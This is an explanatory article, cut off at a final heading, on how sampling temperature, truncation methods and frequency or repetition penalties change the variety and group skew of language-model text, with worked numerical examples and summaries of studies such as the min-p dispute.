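# Sampling temperature and frequency penalty: how they change the variety and bias of language-model text

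## How a language model chooses its next word

Sampling temperature and frequency penalty are two settings that change how a language model's next word is picked, without changing the model itself. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, software uses these likelihoods to pick a word, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. Both settings adjust the model's scores before each pick. Temperature divides the scores by a number, which shifts the odds towards likely words or unlikely ones, depending on the number. Frequency penalty subtracts from a word's score for each time the word has already appeared in the text. People use these settings to make text less repetitive or less predictable, but the settings may also affect who appears in the text and how it describes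 them.

### From scores to a word

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) gives "the" as a single token and splits "cryptocurrency" into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency". The usual method for building the list of tokens starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, so common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. The finished list typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

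Take the unfinished sentence "After the night shift, the nurse hung up". The model turns everything written so far into one long list of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of its own, of the same length, and the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. Logits can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

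$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $e$ is about 2.718, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising $e$ to the power of the logit makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. With a vocabulary of only five tokens and invented logits, the sum looks like this (the last two columns show the effect of truncation, the practice of discarding unlikely tokens):

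| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 3 | 20.09 | 64.3% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| the | 2 | 7.39 | 23.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| his | 1 | 2.72 | 8.7% | 0 | 9.0% |
| their | 0 | 1.00 | 3.2% | 0 | 0 |
| purple | −3 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.72 times as probable, and one whose logit is 2 higher is 7.39 times as probable. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

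Once the model has given each token a probability, the software still has to choose one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this choice to throwing a dart at a line. The line has length 1 and is divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. In the example, "her" takes the stretch from 0 to 0.643, "the" runs from there to 0.879, "his" to 0.966, and so on. The computer then generates a random number between 0 and 1 to decide where the dart lands. If the number is 0.71, the dart lands in the second piece and the next token is "the". Much real software instead adds a random amount to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, which gives the same odds. In both methods, all the randomness comes from this final choice and carries no information about language. The model's own calculation involves no chance,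 so the same text always produces the same logits.

The text now reads "After the night shift, the nurse hung up the", and the model repeats the whole computation with this longer text as input. "Coat" and "phone" may now score high, and "her" very low. A 500-token story takes 500 rounds. Generation stops when the model draws a special token that marks the end of a text, or when it reaches the user's length limit.

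Each word the model picks becomes part of the input for the next pick, so an early draw can affect much of the text that follows. If the random number had been 0.5, it would have fallen below 0.643, and the nurse would have hung up *her* coat. Because of that one random draw, the model would then have been continuing a story about a woman, in which "she" has a high score and "he" a low one.

### Greedy decoding and truncation

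The software can also sample from only some of the possible tokens, or not sample at all. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same request gives the same text every time. The text also tends to be flat and can get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes another more likely.

Greedy decoding can also amplify bias, because it always picks the most likely word. In the example, the odds favour "her" by 64 to 36. Ten separate draws would all produce "her" only about once in eighty tries, but greedy decoding would produce it all ten times. Aboulalaâ illustrates the general point with a continuation that is correct in 45% of cases. A model that always writes it, rather than writing it 45% of the time, over-represents it.

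Drawing from the full vocabulary has a different weakness. One unlikely token, such as "purple" at 0.2%, is harmless, but a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and together they might have a 3% chance of being drawn at each step. Over 500 draws, the chance of never drawing one is 0.97^500, which is less than one in a million. A single unlikely token can spoil everything after it, because the model continues from it as it would from any other.

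Truncation, the standard remedy, discards the unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that a fixed k can let gibberish through when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, and can restrict variety too much when they are spread over many.

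Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, instead keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. That set may contain a single token after "The capital of France is" and hundreds after "The story begins with". In the nurse example, "her" and "the" together reach only 87.9%, so a threshold of 90% also includes "his" but excludes "their". Truncation meant to remove nonsense can therefore also remove a good but less likely token, which then cannot appear at that position however many times the user runs the request.

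### Base models and tuned models

Training determines the logits a model produces, and for most models in public use it has two stages. In the first, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model, and it only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about the second stage, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model may well reply with a question about the capital of Germany, because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text.

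A tuned model, which researchers also call an "instruct model", is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Developers commonly start with supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with good responses. They then train the model on preferences. In the version that Barolo describes, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the model to make answers with high predicted rankings more probable. Some newer methods train on the comparisons directly, without a second network.

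Tuning and temperature both alter the odds of the next token. Tuning changes the network that computes the logits, while temperature and frequency penalty adjust the logits afterward, so their effect depends on the gaps between logits that tuning has left. Training on preferences concentrates probability on the kinds of answer that people preferred. If it raised the probability of "her" from 64% to 99%, for example, random sampling would rarely pick another word.

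### Variety within a text and across texts

Suppose a teacher asks a model ten times for a 300-word essay on whether schools should ban phones. Each essay contains 180 different words, a rich vocabulary for that length. But all ten open with a phone buzzing in a maths lesson, weigh the same two arguments and close with the same appeal to parents, with only a few words changed. Together, the essays total 3,000 words and use perhaps 200 different ones. A reader would find any one essay varied, but would see that the ten are nearly identical.

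Within-text variety is how varied the words and structures of a single text are. Across-text variety is how much separate texts written for the same request differ from one another. The essays have plenty of within-text variety and almost no across-text variety. The opposite is also possible, as when ten essays make ten different arguments but each keeps repeating the same few words. Greedy decoding gives no across-text variety at all, because it produces ten identical essays, whether their vocabulary is rich or poor.

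The distinction applies to ideas as well as words. A model asked a disputed question may set out three viewpoints in its answer, then give the same three to everyone else who asks. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a paper that sorts out the many meanings of "diversity" in this field, Dhingra (2026) calls the spread of viewpoints within one answer intra-response pluralism and the spread between answers inter-response diversity.

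Some measures of variety reflect only variety within a text, while others also reflect variety across texts. *Beware of Words* (Martínez, Hernández and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT's vocabulary, used four measures. It computed two of them over all the texts in a category at once, and the other two on each text separately, averaging the results. The averages don't depend on whether the texts resemble each other. The pooled measures do reflect repetition between texts, but they don't isolate across-text variety because each pool holds answers to different questions. One pool, for example, consists of 126 essays on set topics, and a change of topic brings in new words by itself. Isolating across-text variety requires sending the same request many times and comparing the responses.

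### Who appears, and in what words

The word "bias" also covers two properties, demeaning language and uneven representation of groups, and a text can have one without the other. Suppose the request is now for ten short stories about a nurse. The nurses are all brave, funny and skilled, and no sentence insults anyone, but all ten are women. A program that searches for demeaning words would miss this imbalance, but one that counts pronouns would detect it.

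Choosing mostly women is group skew. The other property, loaded language, is the use of negative, demeaning or stereotyping words, and is measured by how often they occur. Ten stories with five male and five female nurses would have no gender skew, but could still be full of loaded language if the women were all called "hysterical" or "bossy".

Measuring tools separate a text's treatment of social groups from its use of hurtful language. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for testing language models, has one family of measures that counts words associated with particular social groups and another that detects hurtful words. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad scheme for comparing models, has separate scores for how unevenly a model's text mentions different groups, how unevenly it links those groups to stereotyped terms, and how toxic its language is.

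A list of hurtful words will miss a demeaning story told in polite language. Measuring group skew requires a standard of comparison, and the choice of standard can change the result. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares the gender of characters in generated stories with both people's ratings of how male or female an occupation seems and the actual make-up of the US workforce. In a country where nine in ten nurses are women, a set of ten stories with nine female nurses and one male nurse matches the workforce but is far from an even split. A set with ten female nurses would match neither standard, but it would be much closer to the workforce than to an even split.

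Loaded language can show up in a single sentence, but skew like that in the nurse stories appears only across a set of stories, since nothing is wrong with any one story about a nurse who is a woman.

### Why writers care

Someone who writes with a model usually sees only one draft, which makes it hard to notice that the model's texts are alike or skewed in how they portray groups. The writer will probably catch an insult, or a word that appears four times in a paragraph, but can't tell that the opening the model suggested also begins a few hundred other application letters, or that the model makes the nurse a woman for nearly every user. Yet an application letter or a college essay is worth less to its writer if it reads like all the others. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) warns that help from a model may improve each person's text while making different people's texts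 more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also distinguishes the creativity of one piece from the diversity of many people's pieces. Martínez and colleagues raise a longer-term concern about the language itself. People learn words from what they read, so if models come to write much of it, a word that models never use could become rare and eventually drop out of use.

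## Temperature: dividing the scores before the draw

Temperature is a number, T, by which the software divides every logit before the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them, which shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest logits, and a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps, which shifts probability toward the other tokens.

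### The odds rule

To see how much a given temperature helps or hurts, divide one token's probability by another's. Both have the same denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities at T = 1. The new odds between two tokens are their original odds raised to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. At T = 1.5 the power is 2/3, and the same odds shrink to 4.6 to 1.

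Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, because odds above 1 stay above 1 when raised to any positive power. As T approaches 0, the odds of the most probable token against every other token grow without limit, and sampling approaches greedy decoding. Software treats T = 0 as a special case because it can't divide by zero. As T grows, all odds approach 1 to 1, so every token in the vocabulary approaches the same probability.

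At T = 1, with no truncation, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) note this in *Who Gets Unmasked?* for models that write one token after another. For a tuned model, these are the probabilities after tuning, which may be far from those in the text it first learned from.

### An example with four tokens

Suppose only four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. At T = 0.5, squaring them gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. Dividing each by their sum, 0.365, gives the first column below.

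| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Second token | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Third token | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Fourth token | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.17 | 1.65 | 1.81 |
| Equivalent number of equally likely tokens | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how unpredictable the draw is. It is 0 when one token is certain and 2 bits when all four are equally likely. The last row shows 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely options that would make the draw just as unpredictable. That number is about 2 at T = 0.5 and about 3.5 at T = 1.5.

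The fourth token has the largest relative increase in probability. It is more than ten times as likely at T = 1.5 as at T = 0.5, while the second token's probability barely changes.

### From physics to a trade of quality for variety

The name comes from physics. In a gas, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature, so a hot gas often reaches high-energy states that a cold one almost never does. Replacing negative energies with logits gives the formula above. Papers on language-model sampling usually credit Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985). Their paper, *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, describes networks of simple units that search for a state satisfying many constraints at once.

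In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary language models with text generators trained against a second network that tries to tell machine text from human text. Several groups had built such generators, and most had scored only the quality of the results. On one artificial task, where a lower score is better, four of these generators scored between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary language model scored 9.40 at T = 1, but 5.50 at T = 0.4 and 4.58 at T = 0.001. Lowering the temperature gave it a better quality score than all four generators, but made its text less varied. Caccia and colleagues proposed running every model at a range of temperatures and comparing the curves of quality against diversity, a procedure they called a temperature sweep.

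Their sample sentences, from a model trained on news, show the tradeoff between quality and variety. At T = 2 the grammar breaks down. At T = 1 the sentences are grammatical but ramble, and at T = 0.7 they could pass for news agency copy. At T = 0 the model repeats one sentence about a company's share price. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) repeated the temperature sweep on a different generator and found the same pattern.

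Caccia and colleagues also point out that changing the odds of each token is not the same as changing the odds of whole texts. For example, suppose every text is two words long. The first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely words can follow A, but only one can follow B. The B text is the most probable, at 0.40, against 0.06 for each of the ten A texts. If T = 0.5 applied to whole texts, the B text would come up 82% of the time. But the software has to choose the first word before the second exists, so it squares 0.6 and 0.4, and B comes up only 31% of the time. Low temperature favours likely next words, which don't always lead to likely texts. Applying temperature to whole texts would take far too much computation, because every possible text would have to be weighed against every other.

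### Why high temperature ruins text

A higher temperature raises the probability of all the bad tokens in the vocabulary together.

Suppose the four tokens from the example share 97% of the probability, in the same proportions as before, and the other 3% is spread evenly over 50,000 bad tokens. The favourite is then about 800,000 times as probable as any one bad token. At T = 1.5 that lead shrinks to about 8,700, which still sounds safe, but there are 50,000 bad tokens, and together they now outweigh the good ones:

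| Temperature | Chance of drawing a bad token |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 19 million |
| 1 | 3% |
| 1.2 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 95% |

Real tails are not flat, so the exact numbers vary from one position to the next. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an actual model. The prompt defines a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3 that falls to 34.4%. The odds of "light" over "sunlight", the second most probable token, fall from 76:1 to 4.2:1, which is the cube root, as the rule requires. The combined probability of the top six tokens falls from 99.9% to 54%, while that of all the other tokens rises from 0.1% to 46%.

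Each bad token becomes context for the next, so even a small risk at each step can ruin a long answer. Nguyen and colleagues measured how accuracy falls as temperature rises on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models solve in written steps. Without truncation, a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 84.9% right under greedy decoding and 84.8% at T = 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 75.2% at T = 1, 10.4% at T = 1.5 and zero at T = 2.

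### Truncation, and which step comes first

Truncation limits the damage by removing the least likely tokens, but how well it works can depend on whether the software truncates before or after applying the temperature.

For top-k sampling, it makes no difference whether temperature or truncation comes first. Temperature doesn't change the ranking, so the same k tokens survive with the same relative probabilities. For top-p sampling, the order matters a great deal. In the example with 50,000 bad tokens, at T = 1.5 and p = 0.9, truncating first keeps only the best three tokens, which already hold 92% of the probability. If temperature comes first, the four good tokens hold only 29%, so top-p must include about 43,000 bad tokens to reach 90%, and two draws in three produce a bad token.

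Nguyen and colleagues report that the Hugging Face library they first used truncated before applying temperature, while vLLM, another program for running models, applied temperature first, which they describe as the more common practice. When temperature is applied first, a small change in the cut-off can make the text unreadable. They asked people to rate the quality of stories written at T = 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, and top-p scored 7.37 with p = 0.9 but 1.37 with p = 0.95.

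### A cut-off that follows the model's confidence

Two newer methods set the cut-off according to how confident the model is. Min-p sampling, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off is 5% when the top token has a probability of 50%, and 1% when it has a probability of 10%. In the rainbow example at T = 3, the cut-off is 3.44%. "Sunlight" stays in at 8.1%, "water" is narrowly excluded at 3.4%, and rescaling brings "light" back up to 81%.

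The odds rule shows where this protection runs out. If b is the fraction and the temperature comes first, a token survives when

$$\left(\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}}\right)^{1/T} \ge b, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} \ge b^T$$

At T = 3, a cutoff of 0.1 times the most likely token's probability admits any token that originally had at least a thousandth of that token's probability. Raising the temperature further lowers this original threshold, eventually admitting very unlikely tokens.

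*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) describes a method of discarding unlikely tokens that doesn't require the user to choose a cutoff. After applying the temperature, it squares every token's probability, adds up the squares, and discards any token whose probability is below the total. That total is the chance that two separate draws would pick the same token, so it is high when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and low when it is spread over many.

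Even at fairly high temperatures, the rule can leave only one token. In the four-token example at T = 1, the squares add up to 0.365, so only the first token passes and the draw becomes greedy. At T = 1.5 the sum is 0.311, and the second token, at 0.2995, still falls just below it. The second token passes only near T = 2, so a user who raised the temperature from 0 to 1.5 would see no change at this step.

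Tan and colleagues swept the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 on three tuned models. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that two of the models solved, with p = 0.9 for top-p and a fraction of 0.1 for min-p:

| Model and method | T = 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, top-p | 57.0 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B, min-p | 56.5 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 45.7 |
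| Mistral-7B, p-less | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, top-p | 92.9 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, min-p | 93.2 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, p-less | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.8 |

Up to T = 1, the choice of truncation method makes little difference, but above that top-p is the first to fail. Stories showed the same pattern when an automatic judge compared each one with a story the same model had written at T = 1 without truncation. For Llama-2-7B, top-p stories won 62% of these comparisons at T = 1, 4% at T = 1.5 and none at T = 2, while p-less stories won 55%, 58% and 66% at the same temperatures.

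P-less keeps text readable at high temperatures largely by cancelling the temperature's effect, as the diversity scores show. Tan and colleagues measured the variety within answers to a set of science questions by how rarely strings of words repeat. Under p-less, the score was 0.63 at T = 0.5 and 0.64 at T = 2, so quadrupling the temperature changed almost nothing. Top-p reached the maximum score of 1.00 at T = 2, but at that setting the two smaller models answered only about 2% of the questions correctly. Gibberish scores very well on this measure because random tokens seldom repeat.

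### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues credited min-p with more than stability, reporting that it makes text both better and more varied. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose their paper for an oral presentation in 2025. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not support the claim.

Part of that evidence was a survey in which 54 people read sets of three short stories by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They rated each set for quality and for across-text variety, meaning how different the three stories were from one another. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p beat top-p in all settings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper had left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, a third of the data. The paper had also pooled all settings into one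 statistical test, including a setting that used top-p with p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and scored very low for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the higher-variety settings separately, comparing min-p with each other method at each temperature on both ratings. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons, and in only 1 after correcting for the number of tests.

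The survey was also imprecise. It included plain sampling at T = 1 twice, with different stories, and the variety scores were 7.08 the first time and 7.66 the second. That gap of 0.58 is larger than five of the six variety gaps between min-p and the methods it was compared with in the higher-variety settings.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second survey, with temperature applied first and one full-length story per setting. At T = 3, the stricter version of min-p scored 5.80 for quality and top-p scored 1.23, so min-p does protect text at high temperatures. But at T = 1, every method scored between 6.67 and 7.57. The looser version of min-p scored lower for diversity at T = 2 than at T = 1, 5.80 against 6.63, when Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the T = 2 score from the published data. The score originally reported at T = 2 was 7.80, the highest in the survey, which had seemed to show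 that the higher temperature increased diversity.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K on nine models from four families, in both base and tuned versions, at 31 temperatures and with six cut-off settings for each truncation method. They gave each method the same number of tries to find its best combination of settings, and min-p performed about as well as the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

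The two sides disagree mainly about what a fair comparison is. Nguyen and colleagues fix the temperature and ask which method copes best, because they argue that users pick a temperature and stay with it. At T = 2, min-p does best, and Tan and colleagues also found in their independent sweep that it far outperforms top-p there. Schaeffer and colleagues let each method use the temperature that suits it, and min-p's advantage disappears. Their comparison is the better guide for a writer who can change both settings, since that writer can avoid temperatures at which top-p does badly.

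It also fits the variety ratings in the first survey. Under a strict version of min-p, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 made the stories more different from one another, lifting the variety score from 5.83 to 7.60. But plain sampling, which has no truncation to offset, had already scored 7.08 and 7.66 at T = 1.

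## Frequency penalty: marking down words already used

A low temperature makes a model choose its most likely words more often, which can trap it in a loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an early base model, the first sentence of a news story about stranded whales. With top-k sampling at T = 0.7, the model wrote that fishermen had found a whale off the coast of Bundaberg, added a sentence on how it died, and then began the same report again, word for word.

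They measured how common such loops were in 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, counting a passage as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages looped, compared with 0.28% of passages written by people. The rate was 8.86% for top-k sampling at T = 0.7 and 0.66% for plain sampling at T = 0.9.

Holtzman and colleagues also confirmed that each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely, and this held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including ones picked at random. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced the tendency to repetition in the training text. The model looped more when that text was more repetitive, and loops became much rarer when they kept the model from attending to some of the repeated words during training.

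A higher temperature also breaks loops, but it produces more wrong words. *CTRL* (2019), a paper about a model that users steer with short codes, gives the example of asking for the capital of Australia. Random sampling sometimes produces Melbourne or Sydney, while greedy decoding produces Canberra but then tends to loop. The paper's solution was to stay close to greedy decoding while lowering the scores of tokens already in the text, the same principle that frequency penalty uses.

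### Subtracting for each use

OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, defines two penalties in a single formula. In the notation of the earlier sections, it reads:

$$z_i' = z_i - \alpha_f\, c_i - \alpha_p\, [c_i > 0]$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's logit and $c_i$ is the number of times the model has already written that token. The formula subtracts the frequency penalty, $\alpha_f$, once for every use, but subtracts the presence penalty, $\alpha_p$, only once, because the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 otherwise.

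Subtracting from a logit multiplies the token's odds against any unused token. At T = 1 the factor for a frequency penalty is $e^{-\alpha_f c}$:

| Earlier uses | Frequency penalty 0.5 | Frequency penalty 1 | Presence penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 2 billionths | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.37 |

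After a word has been used once, a frequency penalty of 1 and a presence penalty of 1 have the same effect on it. After six uses, the frequency penalty makes the word's odds about 150 times lower than the presence penalty does, and the gap grows with each further use.

OpenAI suggests values between 0.1 and 1 to reduce repetition somewhat. It allows values up to 2 to suppress repetition strongly, but warns that these can noticeably lower quality. A negative value encourages repetition by raising a token's score each time the token appears.

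### Dividing instead of subtracting

The penalty in *CTRL* divides the logit of every used token by a number θ, and the paper recommends about 1.2. Most open-source software offers a version of it called "repetition penalty". Like the presence penalty, it does not depend on how often a token has appeared.

Unlike subtraction, division by the penalty raises negative logits. In the nurse example from the first section, "her" had a logit of 3 and "purple" a logit of −3. Dividing by 1.3 lowers "her" to 2.31, as intended, but raises "purple" to −2.31, making it more likely. Programmers fixed this by multiplying negative logits by θ instead of dividing them.

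In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) described and measured a deeper problem that the fix left. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the zero point is arbitrary, yet the strength of the penalty depends on it. With a θ of 1.3, the penalty lowers the logit of "her" from 3 by 0.69, which halves its odds. If every logit were 10 higher, the model would give the same probabilities before the penalty, but the penalty would lower "her" from 13 to 10 and cut its odds to a twentieth.

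Hollows had five models continue 200 passages greedily, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the two runs were identical. With θ at 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, depending on the model. Those percentages are high partly because two texts rarely match again once they diverge. With a presence penalty of 1, the two runs matched on all 40,000 tokens compared for each model.

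Across five models that Hollows checked, the share of tokens already used that had a positive logit ranged from 17% to 95%. A repetition penalty of 1.2 that works well on one model may therefore be too weak or too strong on another, while a frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from a token's logit for each use on any model.

### Which uses count

OpenAI defines the frequency penalty as counting only tokens the model has generated. According to vLLM's documentation, its frequency and presence penalties work the same way, but its repetition penalty also counts tokens in the prompt.

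Suppose a writer pastes in a page that uses "vibrant" five times and asks for the next paragraph. A frequency penalty starts its count at zero, ignoring the pasted page, so it does nothing to prevent a sixth "vibrant". A repetition penalty marks the word down from the start, along with the characters' names and everything else on the page. In a chat, the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt, so the frequency penalty restarts with each reply and can't stop the model from using the same pet phrase once in every reply.

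### How temperature changes the penalty

vLLM applies the penalties first, then the temperature, then truncation. For a token that has appeared $c$ times and a rival that hasn't appeared, the odds become:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\, e^{-\alpha_f c}\right)^{1/T}$$

A frequency penalty of $\alpha_f$ multiplies the odds of a token already used $c$ times by $e^{-\alpha_f c/T}$ at temperature $T$, so the same penalty has a larger effect at a lower temperature. After three uses, a penalty of 0.5 multiplies a token's odds by 0.37 at T = 1.5, 0.22 at T = 1 and 0.05 at T = 0.5.

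Unlike temperature, a frequency penalty can change the ranking of tokens. A token that is 100 times as probable as the most probable unused token has a logit 4.6 higher. With a penalty of 0.5 per use, it falls below that token after ten uses, whatever the temperature. Temperature only determines how abrupt the change is. At T = 1 the token gradually becomes rarer, whereas under greedy decoding it always ranks above the unused token until its tenth use and is never chosen over it afterwards.

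Some descriptions reverse the order. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a collection of machine-written text for testing detectors, gives formulas that divide by the temperature first and then subtract the penalty. A low temperature then widens the token's lead before the penalty applies. At T = 0.5, the lead in the example grows to 9.2 logits and lasts for eighteen uses instead of nine. As T approaches zero, the penalty stops having an effect. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the order, so a user can't tell from it what a penalty of 0.5 will do at a given temperature.

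Because vLLM truncates last, a penalty can also remove a word altogether. The four tokens in the previous section had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If the text has already used the first one six times, a frequency penalty of 0.5 at T = 1 cuts its probability from 50% to 4.7%. The other three now total more than 95%, so top-p with p = 0.9 keeps them and discards the first.

### Common words and punctuation

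The penalty depends only on the count, so it falls most heavily on the most common tokens in English, such as "the", "of", "and", commas and full stops, which are also the hardest to write without. Where grammar all but requires "the", a model might give it a probability of 99% and the next most likely token 1%. At a frequency penalty of 0.5 and T = 1, ten earlier uses of "the" reduce those odds from 99:1 to 2:3. English prose uses "the" about once every twenty words, so the model would reach that point after some 200 words. A second "shimmering" on the same page does sound repetitive, but the penalty lowers its score by only 0.5.

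The damage therefore grows with length, so a setting that improves a product description may spoil an essay. Some users of OpenAI's models report that at high penalties, punctuation becomes rarer toward the end of a long text and sentences run on into strings of loosely related words. This is consistent with the formula, but the reports are impressions rather than measurements. As a workaround, users suggest manually raising the scores of punctuation tokens through a separate setting.

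*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026), which proposes a replacement for existing penalties, lists names as well as function words among the legitimate repetitions they suppress. Long or unusual names may be affected more, because the penalty counts tokens and a name can consist of several. OpenAI's guide splits "ChatGPT" into "Chat", "G" and "PT". The penalty applies to each token separately, and the count for "G" also rises whenever another word contains it as a separate token.

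The clearest measurements of this kind of harm concern the repetition penalty and come from tasks that require repetition. Hollows asked a model for data in JSON, a format that needs quotation marks, commas and braces at fixed places. Without a penalty, 97% of the results were valid. The valid share fell to 95.5% at θ = 1.1, the default in the popular program Ollama, and to 23% at θ = 1.3. Penalising only the last 64 tokens, an option in one program, cut the valid share from 29% to 12%, because the most recent tokens are largely the punctuation that the format needs next.

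Hollows classifies subtractive penalties as immune to this damage. That seems plausible for a small presence penalty, since a model usually gives a quotation mark a high probability where one belongs, and a single small subtraction won't change the result. It is hard to accept for a frequency penalty, because the subtraction grows with each use. After fifty quotation marks, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the next one's logit by 25.

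Correcting grammar is another such task, because most of a good correction copies the original sentence. *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) tested a range of repetition penalties on Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google. Without a penalty, 45.4% of the model's changes on one test set were right, compared with 40.4% at θ = 1.10 and 48.4% at θ = 0.90, which rewards repetition. The model had apparently been replacing words that needed no correction. A version with extra training for the task didn't benefit in the same way from going below 1. On a second test set, a smaller share of its changes were right at 0.90 than at 0.97.

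### What a count of tokens leaves out

The frequency penalty counts repeated tokens, but writers who complain that a text is repetitive often mean something else. "Big", "large" and "huge" are three different tokens, so a paragraph that makes the same point three times in different words receives hardly any penalty. The penalty also doesn't count sentence patterns. If every sentence in a story opened with a character's name and a verb, the penalty wouldn't lower the scores of those words as long as the names and verbs varied.

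The penalty fails to catch even an exactly repeated phrase if all its tokens are common. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model with a vocabulary of only 256 entries that writes one byte at a time, or roughly one letter in English. The model fell into loops on long inputs, and neither frequency nor presence penalty had any effect. According to the paper, every common letter appears within a few steps, after which the penalty lowers all their scores together and leaves the differences between them much the same. In a normal vocabulary, most tokens are unused at any point, so the penalty does separate old words from new ones, but it doesn't distinguish a looping phrase from ordinary reuse of its words.

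The count also covers only one text. If a user requests ten stories about a nurse, the words in the first nine don't affect the penalty on the tenth. The penalty is also deterministic, so greedy decoding with it returns ten identical stories, though each may have a wider vocabulary than it would without the penalty. The penalty directly affects variety within a text, but it can change variety across texts only by bringing the probabilities of rival tokens closer together, so that random draws differ more often. This effect is small in the opening lines, where nearly every count is still zero.

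### A test on GPT-3

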